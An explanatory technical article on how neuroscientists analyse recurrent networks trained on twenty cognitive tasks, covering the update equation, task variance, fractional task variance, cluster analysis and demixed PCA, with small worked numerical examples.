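# Neuroscience population analyses applied to recurrent networks trained on cognitive tasks

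## The networks, the tasks and the recorded activity

A recurrent neural network is a collection of simple numerical units connected in loops, so that each unit's activity depends on that of the others a moment earlier. Neuroscientists train small recurrent networks on tasks they also give to animals, such as looking towards the place where a light appeared, waiting before responding, or picking the stronger of two stimuli. Once a network performs well, they run it through many trials, store the activity of every unit, and analyse it with the same methods they use on recorded neurons. These methods are called population analyses because they look for structure in the joint activity of many cells.

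Researchers use these networks partly because they resemble brains to some extent. *Training Excitatory-Inhibitory Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks* compared trained networks with neural recordings on several standard tasks and reported that the networks shared many, though not all, features of real neurons. Networks are also more practical to train than animals, since one network can learn twenty tasks at once. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) point out in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* that the time and effort of training animals on many tasks has limited what anyone can learn about brains that switch between them.

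In a 2019 study, Guangyu Robert Yang, Xiao-Jing Wang and colleagues trained a single recurrent network on many cognitive tasks, and much later work reuses their set-up. Yang says in the Simons Foundation's plain-language account of the study, *Multitasking Neural Networks Balance Specialization With Flexibility*, that the group wanted to understand why the brain has multiple areas and suspected that doing many tasks requires specialised parts.

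### The update equation

The reference network in that study has 256 units. Their activity moves forward in steps of 20 milliseconds by one rule:

$$\mathbf{r}_t = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{r}_{t-1} + \alpha\, f\left(W_{rec}\,\mathbf{r}_{t-1} + W_{in}\,\mathbf{u}_t + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_t\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{r}_t$ lists the activity of the 256 units at step $t$, where a unit's activity is a rough analogue of a neuron's firing rate. The number $\alpha$ is the step length divided by the units' time constant of 100 milliseconds, which gives 0.2. At each step, a unit's new activity is 80 per cent of its previous activity plus 20 per cent of its new drive. The network is called "leaky" because a unit without any drive loses activity, falling to a third of its starting level within 100 milliseconds.

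The drive comes from the expression in brackets. The matrix $W_{rec}$ carries activity between units and holds 65,536 weights, one for each ordered pair. $W_{in}$ carries the inputs $\mathbf{u}_t$ into the network, $\mathbf{b}$ gives each unit a constant background input, and $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_t$ is random noise, drawn independently for every unit at each time step. The activation function $f$ then turns the sum into an activity. In the reference network $f$ is softplus, $\ln(1+e^x)$, which is close to zero when $x$ is strongly negative and close to $x$ when $x$ is large. Activities therefore never fall below zero and have no upper limit, which strongly affects whether units fall into groups. Finally, $W_{out}$ maps the 256 activities to the outputs.

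The network has 85 input channels. The fixation input stays at 1 while the network should hold fixation and drops to 0 to signal that it should respond. Two rings of 32 channels carry the stimuli, one for each of two modalities, such as motion and colour. Each channel in a ring responds most strongly to one direction on the circle, so a stimulus at 90 degrees produces a bump of activity centred on the channels tuned to 90 degrees. The remaining 20 channels are the rule input, with one channel per task. The current task's channel stays at 1 for the whole trial and the others stay at 0. The outputs are a fixation output and another ring of 32 channels for the direction of the response. A trial counts as correct if the network holds fixation for as long as it should and then responds within 36 degrees of the target.

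Training is supervised. The researchers specify the desired output at every time step of a trial, and a gradient method adjusts all the weights to reduce the squared difference between target and output. The targets do not specify the network's internal activity. Each batch contains 64 trials of a single task, and the batches come in random order, so the network learns all the tasks side by side. Yang and colleagues drew the tasks equally often, except for two that require the network to ignore one modality. They drew those five times as often because training otherwise stalled with the network weighing both modalities equally, whatever the rule, which still scored close to 75 per cent.

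### Twenty tasks and one trial

The tasks fall into five families. In their names, Dly means delayed, RT reaction time, Ctx context-dependent and MultSen multisensory.

| Family | Tasks | What a correct response requires |
|---|---|---|
| Go | Go, RT Go, Dly Go | Respond in the direction of the stimulus: at the go signal, at once, or after a delay |
| Anti | Anti, RT Anti, Dly Anti | The same, but in the opposite direction |
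| Decision-making (DM) | DM 1, DM 2, Ctx DM 1, Ctx DM 2, MultSen DM | Two stimuli appear together; respond towards the stronger one. In the Ctx tasks, judge by one modality and ignore the other; in MultSen DM, combine both |
| Delayed decision-making | Dly DM 1, Dly DM 2, Ctx Dly DM 1, Ctx Dly DM 2, MultSen Dly DM | The same comparisons, with a delay between the two stimuli |
| Matching | DMS, DNMS, DMC, DNMC | Two stimuli appear in sequence; respond only if they match (DMS, DMC) or only if they do not (DNMS, DNMC), by direction or by category |

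The tasks overlap heavily. *Separating the what and how of compositional computation* (2025) formalizes the overlap in such task families by treating each trial as a sequence of epochs $z_t$ from a set shared by all tasks. Each task $c$ is defined by the probabilities of moving from one epoch to the next, $p(z_t = i \mid z_{t-1} = j, c) = \Lambda^c_{ij}$. In these terms, Dly Go and Dly Anti are roughly Go and Anti with a memory epoch inserted. Training rewards only the outputs, so whether a trained network divides its work in the same way has to be tested empirically.

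Researchers still use and expand the task set. *Winning the lottery with neural connectivity constraints* (2022) added tasks that require estimating an interval or producing an output that drifts around the circle, bringing the total to up to 132. *Brain-Like Processing Pathways Form in Models With Heterogeneous Experts* (2025) trained its models on a version with 82 tasks.

In a Dly Go trial with the stimulus at 90 degrees, only the fixation input and the Dly Go channel of the rule input are on at first. Driscoll and colleagues call this the context period. The stimulus period begins when a bump around 90 degrees appears on one of the stimulus rings. The bump then vanishes, and a memory period of 200, 400, 800 or 1,600 milliseconds follows. Finally, the fixation input drops to zero, and the network should produce a bump around 90 degrees on its output ring. Each of these stretches of constant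 input is one task period.

The inputs during the memory period are identical to those during the context period, as Driscoll and colleagues observe of their version of the task, so the remembered direction can only be stored in the activity of the units. The recurrent weights have to keep regenerating that activity during the delay. A delay of 1,600 milliseconds is 80 steps, and after 80 steps of pure leak, less than a ten-millionth of the original activity would remain.

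### What the researcher records

After training, the researcher freezes the weights, usually switches off the noise, and runs the network through a grid of stimulus conditions in every task. The result is an array indexed by unit, time, condition and task. One entry might be the activity of unit 145 at 600 milliseconds into a Dly Go trial with the stimulus at 90 degrees. For a single task with two-second trials, a thousand conditions produce 25.6 million entries.

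Recordings from animals come in the same form. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations*, for example, arranges its data with one row per neuron and one column per combination of condition and time. However, an electrode records only a sample of the cells, with noise, while the network's array includes every unit.

One column of that table, the activities of all units at one moment, is the population state. It is a point in a space with one axis per unit (256 in the reference network), and a trial traces a path through this space. *Manifolds in the Medial Premotor Cortex During Switching From Attending to Tapping* describes the activity of monkeys' neurons in the same terms. Two units are enough to show the main ideas. Suppose a stimulus is either left or right, the rule is either A or B, and the two units respond as follows.

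| Stimulus | Rule | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | A | 8 | 6 | 14 | 2 |
| right | B | 6 | 8 | 14 | −2 |
| left | A | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| left | B | 2 | 4 | 6 | −2 |

Both units change their activity with both the stimulus and the rule, which is what mixed selectivity means. Yet the sum of the two activities depends only on the stimulus, and the difference depends only on the rule. If we plot unit 1 on the horizontal axis and unit 2 on the vertical, the stimulus moves the state along one diagonal and the rule moves it along the other. Each diagonal is a one-dimensional subspace; in a larger network, a subspace may be a plane or have more dimensions. If the stimulus had changed only unit 1 and the rule only unit 2, the structure would have been unit-aligned, and we could have found it by looking at the units one by one.

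Principal component analysis (PCA) finds such directions from the spread of the data. It subtracts the mean, takes the direction along which the states vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of what is left, and so on. In mathematical terms these directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. For the four states above,

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 3 \\ 3 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

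with eigenvalues 8 and 2. The first component is the stimulus diagonal and accounts for 80 per cent of the variance; the second is the rule diagonal. Unit by unit there would be nothing to see, since each unit has a variance of 5.

PCA separated the stimulus from the rule here partly by luck. It does not use those labels, and it separated the two only because the stimulus moves the state further than the rule does. If both moved it equally far, the two eigenvalues would be equal, and any pair of perpendicular directions would do as well as any other. PCA is reliable for compression. *Multiregion neuronal activity* notes that across many brain areas a few dimensions explain most of the variance of hundreds of neurons. The same is true of networks. Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, trained a network of 50 units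 on one context-dependent decision task and found 97.9 per cent of the variance in eight components.

The two-unit picture is simpler than real neurons in one respect, because the effects of its two variables add up. Going from left to right adds 4 to unit 1 under either rule. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* classifies mixing as nonlinear if the effect of one variable depends on the value of the other. A unit with activity 8 for right under rule A and 2 for every other combination would be an example. Some neuroscientists reserve the term mixed selectivity for the nonlinear kind, and *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* reports that the purely linear kind appears only marginally in recordings. Adding the nonlinear unit lets a weighted sum separate the pair "right under A, left under B" from the other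 two combinations, which no weighted sum of units 1 and 2 alone can do.

### Clustered, compositional, both or neither

Yang and colleagues ask whether their network is clustered and whether it is compositional. A network is clustered if its units fall into groups whose members vary with the stimulus in the same subset of tasks. It is compositional if it performs a task by combining parts it also uses in other tasks. Yang and colleagues treat these as separate properties and describe all four combinations, using the Go, Dly Go, Anti and Dly Anti tasks to illustrate them.

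| | Compositional | Not compositional |
|---|---|---|
| Clustered | One group of units remembers in both delayed tasks; another reverses the direction in both Anti tasks | Each task has a private group of units and shares nothing |
| Not clustered | The shared parts exist as directions in the space of population states, but every unit contributes to all of them | Random connections mix stimuli and rules; every unit takes part in everything and no part recurs |

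Multiplying every population state of a network from the top-left cell by a rotation matrix $M$ produces the bottom-left case. The rotation preserves distances and angles between states. It also preserves relations between sums and differences of states, because $M(\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b}) = M\mathbf{a} - M\mathbf{b}$. If the step from Go to Dly Go equalled the step from Anti to Dly Anti before the rotation, it still does afterwards. The clusters disappear, because they depended on individual axes and a generic rotation mixes each axis with all the others. The top-right cell shows that clusters can also occur without any shared part.

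The rotation applies only to the recording, not to the network that produced it. The update equation applies $f$ to each unit separately, and some of the rotated activities could be negative, which softplus cannot produce. Although the unit axes have no special role in the geometry of the states, they do in the network's computation, so training may well favour some cells of the table over others.

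Some trained networks have structure that does not line up with single units. Driscoll and colleagues found clusters of this kind in networks with a different activation function. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) retrained networks on 11 of the original tasks. In one network, they could disrupt one task while largely sparing another by silencing directions, but not by silencing units. This shows only that two tasks with little in common use separate subspaces. Compositionality also requires related tasks to reuse the same subspaces.

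### Known weights and unknown mechanism

Such a network is well suited to testing a population analysis because all of its roughly 96,000 weights and biases can be inspected. Yang and colleagues lesioned a unit by setting its outgoing weights to zero and then ran the tasks again, a procedure that requires no surgery and is fully reversible. They also trained 256 networks with different design choices, and Driscoll and colleagues trained three networks at each of 48 settings, whereas the monkey recordings that Yang's group used for comparison came from two animals.

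A result from a single trained network may be specific to that network, so it matters to train several on the same task. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found qualitatively different solutions to each task it examined, though they came from only a handful of dynamical mechanisms. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) likewise obtained several internal structures from one task and one loss function, with one group of units staying relatively independent across most runs.

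To grade a method, one would like to know the right answer beforehand, but a trained network's weights don't provide it. They determine what every unit will do next without showing, in a form a person can use, how the network solves the task. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) raised this problem early. We know the connections, dynamics and whole training history of artificial networks, but what it would mean to understand them remains an open question. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), Lillicrap and Kording went further and doubted that a compact account of a trained network need exist. They note that three rules are enough for unbeatable tic-tac-toe, but nobody has found anything comparable for Go, and a network that plays Go well has to reflect the complexity of the game.

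Their argument is weaker here because it rests on the complexity of the world a network learns from, and a short program generates every trial of the twenty tasks. It is therefore reasonable to hope for a compact description of the trained network, but finding one can be hard even when the network is small. Langdon and Engel's network has 50 units and performs one task, yet the connections responsible for its choices were not obvious from the weight matrix. Earlier analyses, which looked for directions correlated with task variables, had found little suppression of the irrelevant stimulus in such networks. Langdon and Engel instead fitted a circuit of eight interacting nodes to the activity, and in that circuit the context nodes inhibit the irrelevant stimulus. Their circuit reproduced the activity with $r^2 = 0.96$ on held-out data, but they did not treat this fit as proof. They also altered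 the large network's connections based on the small circuit and checked that its choices changed as predicted.

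## Task variance and the clusters of units it finds

Langdon and Engel's network had only one task, whereas the network in the 2019 study by Yang's group had twenty. To find out which of its 256 units take part in which task, the group measured how much each unit's activity changes when the stimulus changes and the task stays the same. They called this the task variance. A unit's average activity is a poor guide to whether it takes part, because a unit can be active throughout a task without distinguishing one stimulus from another.

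### From activity to task variance

With the noise switched off, the group ran each task under many stimulus conditions. In the decision-making tasks, for example, these covered directions all round the circle and a range of differences in strength between the two stimuli. At every time step they computed the variance of a unit's activity across the conditions. Finally they averaged these variances over the trial, leaving out the fixation period before the first stimulus. For unit $i$ and task $A$,

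$$TV_i(A) = \Big\langle \big[\, r_i(j,t) - \langle r_i(j',t)\rangle_{j'} \,\big]^2 \Big\rangle_{j,t}$$

where $r_i(j,t)$ is the unit's activity at time $t$ in condition $j$, and angle brackets stand for an average over whatever their subscripts name.

Suppose a stimulus can appear in four directions, and three units respond as follows at some moment in the Go task.

| Unit | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° | Variance |
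|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Q | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| R | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

If the units respond like this for half of the trial and their activity does not vary with the stimulus for the other half, their task variances are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.

P and Q have the same task variance even though they prefer opposite directions. Yang's group intended this, because a network needs units for every direction, and a measure that separated units by preferred direction would put units that do the same job in different clusters. However, we can't tell from task variance what a unit encodes. In the Anti task, the correct response is always opposite the stimulus, so a unit that encodes the stimulus and a unit that encodes the response can have the same task variance.

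Suppose unit R's activity is 5 throughout the Go task and 1 throughout the Anti task. Its activity then distinguishes the two tasks perfectly, but its task variance is zero in both. A unit whose activity rises at the same rate on every trial, and so tracks elapsed time, also has zero task variance. The group acknowledges this in its methods.

They then removed such units by adding up each unit's variances over all tasks and dropping units with a total below 0.001. (A unit at that limit that responds in only one task has a standard deviation of about 0.03 there.) They reasoned that units with so little variance mostly follow the injected noise, and found that the exact threshold made little difference. That reasoning holds for silent units but not for R, which is strongly active. Units that carry only the rule may well matter to the computation. In Langdon and Engel's eight-node circuit, for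 instance, context nodes suppress the irrelevant stimulus. A map based on task variance would leave out any unit that did this without itself responding to the stimuli.

The numbers also depend on the conditions the researcher chooses. In training, the two stimuli of an immediate decision task differed from their average strength by at most 0.08, but the analysis used differences of up to 0.2. A unit that responds only to large differences would therefore look more involved in the task than it was during training.

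### Sorting units by their profiles

Each remaining unit now has a profile of 20 task variances. Yang's group divided every profile by its own largest entry, so that each unit scores 1 in the task where it varies most:

$$\widehat{TV}_i(A) = \frac{TV_i(A)}{\max_B TV_i(B)}$$

Three units and two tasks are enough to show the effect. The last column previews fractional task variance, a second measure that compares the two tasks directly.

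| Unit | TV in task A | TV in task B | Normalized A | Normalized B | FTV(A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.0002 | 0.0018 | 0.11 | 1.00 | −0.8 |

Unit 3 has a total variance of 0.002, just enough to stay in the analysis. After normalization, its profile is the mirror image of unit 1's, although its activity in its best task varies about 22 times less (in standard deviations). Normalization keeps the most active units from dominating the clustering, but it also gives a unit whose activity barely varies as much weight as one that may drive the response. A map of normalized variances therefore shows the units' task preferences, and a large cluster in it need not be important.

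The group then sorted the profiles with k-means. This algorithm starts with $k$ centres, assigns each unit to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its units, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments settle. The researcher has to supply $k$. The group tried every value from 2 to 30 and scored each result with the silhouette score, which for a single unit is

$$s_i = 1 - \frac{d_{i,\text{intra}}}{d_{i,\text{inter}}}$$

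Here $d_{i,\text{intra}}$ is the unit's average distance to the other members of its cluster, and $d_{i,\text{inter}}$ is its average distance to the units of the nearest other cluster. A unit at an average distance of 0.2 from its own cluster and 0.8 from the nearest other cluster scores 0.75. The group averaged the score over all units and chose the $k$ with the highest average.

This procedure compares different numbers of clusters but does not test whether there are any clusters at all. Suppose the profiles lay evenly spaced along a line, with no groups. With $k=2$, k-means would cut the line in half, and the average silhouette score would be about 0.63. Three or more clusters would score lower, so the procedure would select two. It could not select one, because the search starts at two. A count of two may therefore mean that a network has no clusters. Evidence that the groups are real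 has to come from elsewhere, for example from retraining the network, examining its weights, or silencing a group of units.

### The clusters of the reference network

The text of the 2019 study reports about 15 clusters in the example network, but the figure showing them numbers only 12. The exact count matters less than how the clusters correspond to the design of the tasks. Training gave the network no indication that the tasks belong to families, since the rule channels have no built-in similarity.

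One cluster specialises in the three Anti tasks. Two others are involved in decisions, one for stimuli in the first modality and one for stimuli in the second. Activity in a fourth cluster varies with the stimulus in both the delayed and the immediate decision tasks. Yang's group took this overlap to suggest that the network uses a common substrate for remembering and deciding. A single task can involve units from several clusters.

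The group also found these results in independently trained networks with the same settings. This replication is better evidence for the clusters than a silhouette score, since accidental clusters would be unlikely to correspond to the same families of tasks again. When the group lesioned each cluster, performance fell on particular sets of tasks.

Units in the same cluster can have different incoming and outgoing weights because they prefer different stimulus directions, as P and Q do. A cluster is therefore more like a small population that covers the circle of directions for a certain set of tasks than like many copies of one unit.

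### Comparing two tasks

The map of all units and tasks is convenient for an overview, but it is hard to read off how two particular tasks relate. For this, Yang's group defined the fractional task variance. If a unit's task variance is $a$ in task A and $b$ in task B, then

$$FTV = \frac{a-b}{a+b}$$

FTV runs from −1, for a unit that varies with the stimulus only in task B, to +1, for a unit that does so only in task A. Unit 1 in the table above has an FTV of $(0.9-0.1)/(0.9+0.1) = 0.8$. Its variance is nine times as large in task A as in task B, so the standard deviation of its activity is three times as large. The normalization step doesn't change FTV, because dividing both variances by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged.

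For each pair of tasks, the researcher computes the FTV of every unit active in at least one of the two and draws a histogram of the values. Twenty tasks give 190 pairs, and so 190 histograms. Yang's group informally distinguished five shapes among them.

| Pattern | Example pair (A, B) | Shape of the histogram | What it means for the units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint | DM 1, Anti | Peaks at both ends, little between | Few units respond to the stimulus in both tasks |
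| Inclusive | Dly DM 1, DM 1 | Strongly skewed towards +1 | Every unit selective in DM 1 is also selective in Dly DM 1, which has further units of its own |
| Mixed | DM 1, Ctx DM 1 | One broad peak around 0 | Most units take part in both tasks, in varying proportions |
| Disjoint-equal | Ctx DM 1, Ctx DM 2 | Peaks at both ends and one near 0 | Each task has a private group, and both use a third group about equally |
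| Disjoint-mixed | DMC, DNMC | Many units at the ends, the rest spread between | Many private units, and shared ones that favour one task or the other |

These are names for typical shapes, and the group did not set numerical boundaries between them. The shapes seem stable. For the disjoint pair, for example, one network's histogram closely matched the average over 20 networks. The shapes also depend on the unit axes, since the histograms changed clearly when the group rotated the population states at random.

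The two context-dependent tasks, Ctx DM 1 (judge by the first modality) and Ctx DM 2 (judge by the second), show what FTV can add to clustering. The group selected the units at each end of the histogram and those in the middle. Their cut-offs (above 0.9, below 0.1, and between 0.4 and 0.6) make sense only on a scale from 0 to 1, which is also the scale of the accompanying figure. On the scale from −1 to +1, they correspond to values above 0.8, below −0.8, and between −0.2 and 0.2.

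The weights of these groups form a simple circuit. Input channels of the first modality send strongly direction-tuned connections to the group that is active in Ctx DM 1, but not to the group for Ctx DM 2. The two private groups each excite themselves and inhibit each other, and both excite the shared group. The rule channel for Ctx DM 2 sends negative weights to the private group for Ctx DM 1, which explains why that group falls silent when the second modality is relevant. Some relation between activity and weights was expected, since activity depends on the weights, but the researchers sorted the units by activity alone, which did not guarantee groups with interpretable connections.

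### Shared units and shared computations

FTV is better at showing that two tasks are separate than at showing that they share something, because it doesn't measure how units vary together. A unit's task variance is one diagonal entry of a covariance matrix like the one in the earlier two-unit example, averaged over time. The calculation leaves out the off-diagonal entries, which record how units vary together.

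Suppose that in task A two units always rise and fall together as the stimulus changes, and that in task B one rises whenever the other falls. Their covariance matrices could be

$$C_A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C_B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both units have a variance of 1 in both tasks, so both have an FTV of 0. Yet the stimulus moves the population state along one diagonal in task A and along the perpendicular diagonal in task B. A histogram with a single peak at zero therefore cannot show whether two tasks perform the same computation or only use the same units.

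Peaks at the two ends are more informative. If the units that vary in task A stay constant across stimuli in task B, and vice versa, the two tasks must move the state along different axes, so their subspaces cannot overlap. The disjoint relation between DM 1 and Anti is therefore firmer than the mixed relation between DM 1 and Ctx DM 1. Task variances alone also do not establish that the cluster serving both delayed and immediate decisions does the same thing in both.

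Two other factors can shift FTV even for a single unit, and the first is the length of the trial. Suppose a unit has a variance of 0.5 whenever the stimulus is on and zero otherwise, and the stimulus is on for half the trial in task A and a quarter of it in task B. The unit's task variances are 0.25 and 0.125, so its FTV is 0.33, although it responds to the stimulus identically in both tasks.

The other is noise, which researchers can switch off in a network but not in an animal. Noise adds to the measured variance in both tasks. If it added 0.5 to each of unit 1's variances, the unit's FTV would fall from 0.8 to 0.4. A strongly specialised neuron can therefore look mixed, so Yang's group had to merge 36 stimulus conditions into four before applying the measure to monkey recordings.

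### Variance in each task period

Averaging over the whole trial also hides when a unit contributes. A unit that holds a direction during the delay and a unit that produces the response afterwards may have the same profile across tasks. Yang's group made a first attempt to separate such units by computing variances for parts of the trial. They found a cluster whose activity varied with the stimulus during the response but not while the stimulus was on, so its units presumably produce responses.

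Driscoll and colleagues made this finer division their main measure. They treat each task period separately because every change of input effectively makes the network a different dynamical system. They also compute the variance through time, without averaging it, to capture the dynamics. Because their training penalised high activity, they argue that any activity a unit shows is likely to help with the task. They therefore have more reason to interpret a unit's variance as a contribution to the task than they would without the penalty.

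They used 15 of the 20 tasks. Their networks receive each modality as two numbers, the sine and cosine of the direction multiplied by the strength, so a modality cannot present two stimuli at once. They arrange the measurements in what they call the variance matrix, with one column per unit and one row for each period of each task. As before, they divide each column by its largest entry.

To find groups, they use hierarchical clustering by Ward's method. It begins with every unit in a group of its own and repeatedly merges the two groups whose union adds least to the variance within groups. For groups $G$ and $H$ with mean profiles $\bar{g}$ and $\bar{h}$, the cost of a merger is

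$$\Delta(G,H) = \frac{|G|\,|H|}{|G|+|H|}\,\lVert \bar{g} - \bar{h} \rVert^2$$

where $|G|$ is the number of units in $G$. The mergers form a tree, or dendrogram. Driscoll and colleagues build one tree for the units and another for the task periods, and they cut each at the height that gives the best silhouette score for between 3 and 40 clusters.

They preferred a tree to k-means because the computations seemed to form a hierarchy. The first branching separates stimulus computations from response computations, and later ones make subtler distinctions, such as between responding towards a stimulus and responding away from it. They acknowledge that where they cut the tree to form clusters is arbitrary. Their example network has 128 units in clusters labelled a to z, an average of about five units per cluster. For some later experiments they merged neighbouring clusters.

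When they sorted the rows and columns, blocks appeared in which a group of units varied strongly in a group of similar periods. Some of these divisions would be hard to see in whole-trial variances:

- Producing a response turned out to involve at least two groups. One serves tasks in which the network has to react to a stimulus the moment it arrives. The other serves tasks in which the network responds from memory, with no new information during the response.
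- Memory also divides. One set of units varies during the memory periods of the category tasks, where the network stores only the category of the first stimulus. Other units are at work in tasks that require its exact direction.
- Certain periods stand alone. The immediate Anti task and the two tasks of matching exact directions each have a period that does not group with any other.

The third point helps check the method. If clustering only reflected the network and input channels that all the tasks share, we would not expect it to isolate the tasks with the most unusual demands. Driscoll and colleagues found that mostly the same tasks stood alone under other training settings.

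They also devised a way to compare networks. Units don't correspond across networks, but the task periods are the same. So the researchers correlate every pair of rows within a network, which gives a table of how similarly any two periods engage its units, and then correlate these tables across networks. Trained networks were more similar to one another than to untrained networks, so the blocks depend partly on learning and not only on the inputs or the architecture.

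The finer matrix still contains only the diagonal of the covariance, which is each unit's variance. Driscoll and colleagues describe it as measuring how far activity evolves in similar subspaces, which is somewhat more than it can show. They tested this directly for selected pairs of tasks. In five networks, principal components computed from the stimulus period of one category task also captured the activity of the other category task. For the delayed Anti task and the immediate Go task, which have little in common, the components of one captured little of the other's activity.

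### Networks that work from images

*A Dataset and Architecture for Visual Reasoning with a Working Memory* (Yang, Ganichev and colleagues, 2018) also applied the measure to a larger network that receives images, drawing on an earlier preprint before the 2019 study appeared in print. The network receives an instruction in simple English and a short sequence of images, and answers with a word or by pointing. It learned 44 tasks built from eight basic operations, such as selecting an object, reading its colour or comparing two attributes. A recurrent controller coordinates the other parts of the network and takes several "pondering" steps for each image.

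They computed task variance for the controller's units from 256 examples of each task and averaged it over the pondering steps. They dropped units with a total variance below 0.01 and tasks on which the network was less than 90 per cent accurate. The second rule is sensible, because one can learn little about how a task is done from a unit's variance when the network cannot do the task.

However, task variance means something different in the visual-reasoning network, because the instruction can vary within a task. Questions about a red object and a green object may belong to the same task, whereas in the reference network the instruction is the same on every trial of a task. A unit that responds to the word "red" therefore has a positive task variance even if the images have no effect on its activity. The controller's units did form clusters with different task preferences, but these could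 reflect the instructions, the images or the reasoning that connects them. The researchers call the analysis preliminary.

In *Decoding the Enigma*, Sikarwar and Zhang (2023) applied the method to a benchmark of ten working-memory tasks taken from experiments on people. In one task, squares on a grid light up one after another and the network has to recall where they were. In another, it has to recall a series of patterns in order. They trained several kinds of network on all ten tasks together and analysed a 256-unit LSTM, a recurrent network whose learned gates control what it stores and discards.

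They found eight clusters. One specialises in recalling the positions of the squares. Another is active in two tasks that depend on order, recalling a series of patterns and recognising its members one by one. FTV histograms again showed that some units preferred one task and others were equally active in both. For example, most units were far more selective when the network had to judge whether a pattern built up over time was symmetrical than when it had to switch between two simple judgements of position. Silencing particular clusters lowered accuracy on the corresponding tasks.

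The interpretation of these clusters is less certain than in the reference network, where all twenty tasks use the same two rings of stimulus channels. In the benchmark, different tasks use different pictures, and the two order tasks begin identically, with a series of half-filled six-by-six grids. Units that specialise in such grids would therefore form a cluster that looks as if it served memory for order. Separating the two explanations would require tasks that depend on order but show other pictures, or tasks that show the same grids but do not depend on order. The benchmark has one task close to the second kind, in which the network only has to recognise which of two grids it saw before, so its place in the clustering would help to separate them.

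The cluster analysis covers all ten tasks, including one that nearly all of the models failed to learn, a memory task with distracting problems in between. The 2018 study would have left out such a task, because it excluded any with accuracy below 90 per cent.

Sikarwar and Zhang, who trained networks with 96, 256 and 1,024 units, add that clusters emerged mostly in networks of lower capacity. Yang's group had seen similar results in all their networks, which ranged from 128 to 512 units. The 1,024-unit networks lie well outside that range, so the two studies disagree less than they seem to. Sikarwar and Zhang's finding suggests that units specialise partly because capacity is limited, and that the clusters in a 256-unit network may not appear in a larger network trained on the same tasks.

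## Demixed principal components and tensor decompositions of network activity

Demixed principal component analysis (dPCA) and tensor decompositions can reveal patterns in which many units change together, which task variance misses because it is computed for each unit separately. In dPCA, the researcher first labels the variables, such as the stimulus or the decision, and the method then finds directions in the space of population states that each carry mainly one of them. Tensor decompositions describe activity across units, time and trials as a sum of a few simple patterns, without using labels. This also makes them useful for following a network while it learns.

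### Dividing a unit's activity between variables

dPCA begins with the same arithmetic as an analysis of variance. Suppose a task has two stimuli and two decisions, and one unit has these mean activities at some moment in the trial:

| | Decision 1 | Decision 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus A | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Stimulus B | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| Mean | 4 | 8 | 6 |

Stimulus B raises activity 3 above the overall mean of 6, and stimulus A lowers it 3 below, so the stimulus effect is 3. The decision effect, calculated the same way, is 2. If the two effects added up, the four activities would be 1, 5, 7 and 11. The actual activities are each 1 higher or lower than these values, and this difference is the interaction between stimulus and decision.

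The variance of the four activities is $3^2 + 2^2 + 1^2 = 9 + 4 + 1 = 14$. The stimulus accounts for 64 per cent of this unit's variance, the decision for 29 per cent and the interaction for 7 per cent. The three parts add up exactly to the total because every stimulus occurs with every decision and each combination counts equally.

Activity also changes over the course of a trial, so the full split for unit $i$ has one more part:

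$$x_i(t,s,d) = \bar{x}_i + x_i^{time}(t) + x_i^{stim}(t,s) + x_i^{dec}(t,d) + x_i^{int}(t,s,d)$$

The part $x_i^{time}$, which neuroscientists call condition-independent activity, is the unit's average over all conditions at time $t$ minus its overall mean. All the variation in a unit that ramps up identically on every trial is condition-independent. Clustering by task variance leaves such units out, whereas dPCA captures their activity in separate components.

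### The loss, the decoder and the encoder

The split concerns single units. Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2014), in *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas*, turned it into a search for directions. Let $X$ be the table of activities, with one row per unit and one column for each combination of condition and time, after subtracting every unit's mean. Splitting each row as above gives one table $X_\phi$ for each part $\phi$ (time, stimulus, decision and interaction). dPCA then minimises

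$$L = \sum_\phi \lVert X_\phi - F_\phi D_\phi X \rVert^2$$

The decoder $D_\phi$ is a set of weights that maps the population state to a few numbers, the demixed components. The encoder $F_\phi$ maps those numbers back to a pattern across all the units. For the stimulus term, the decoder receives all of $X$, with time and decision still mixed in, but the reconstruction is compared with the stimulus part alone. The error is therefore small only if the decoder filters out everything else. Ordinary PCA minimises $\lVert X - FDX \rVert^2$, which doesn't use labels, and it uses the same perpendicular axes for decoding and encoding.

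A two-unit example shows why dPCA needs separate encoder and decoder axes. Suppose the stimulus adds $s = \pm 3$ to unit 1 and nothing to unit 2, while the decision adds $d = \pm 2$ to both. The population state is then $(s+d,\ d)$. The stimulus moves the state along the axis of unit 1, so its encoder is $(1, 0)$. But unit 1 alone does not give $s$, because its activity also includes $d$. The stimulus decoder has to be $(1, -1)$, which subtracts unit 2 from unit 1 and gives exactly $s$. For the decision, the encoder is $(1, 1)$ and the decoder is unit 2 alone.

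PCA applied to the same states gives a first component of about $0.93\,s + 1.29\,d$. The stimulus accounts for 54 per cent of its variance and the decision for 46 per cent, so naming the component after either would be misleading.

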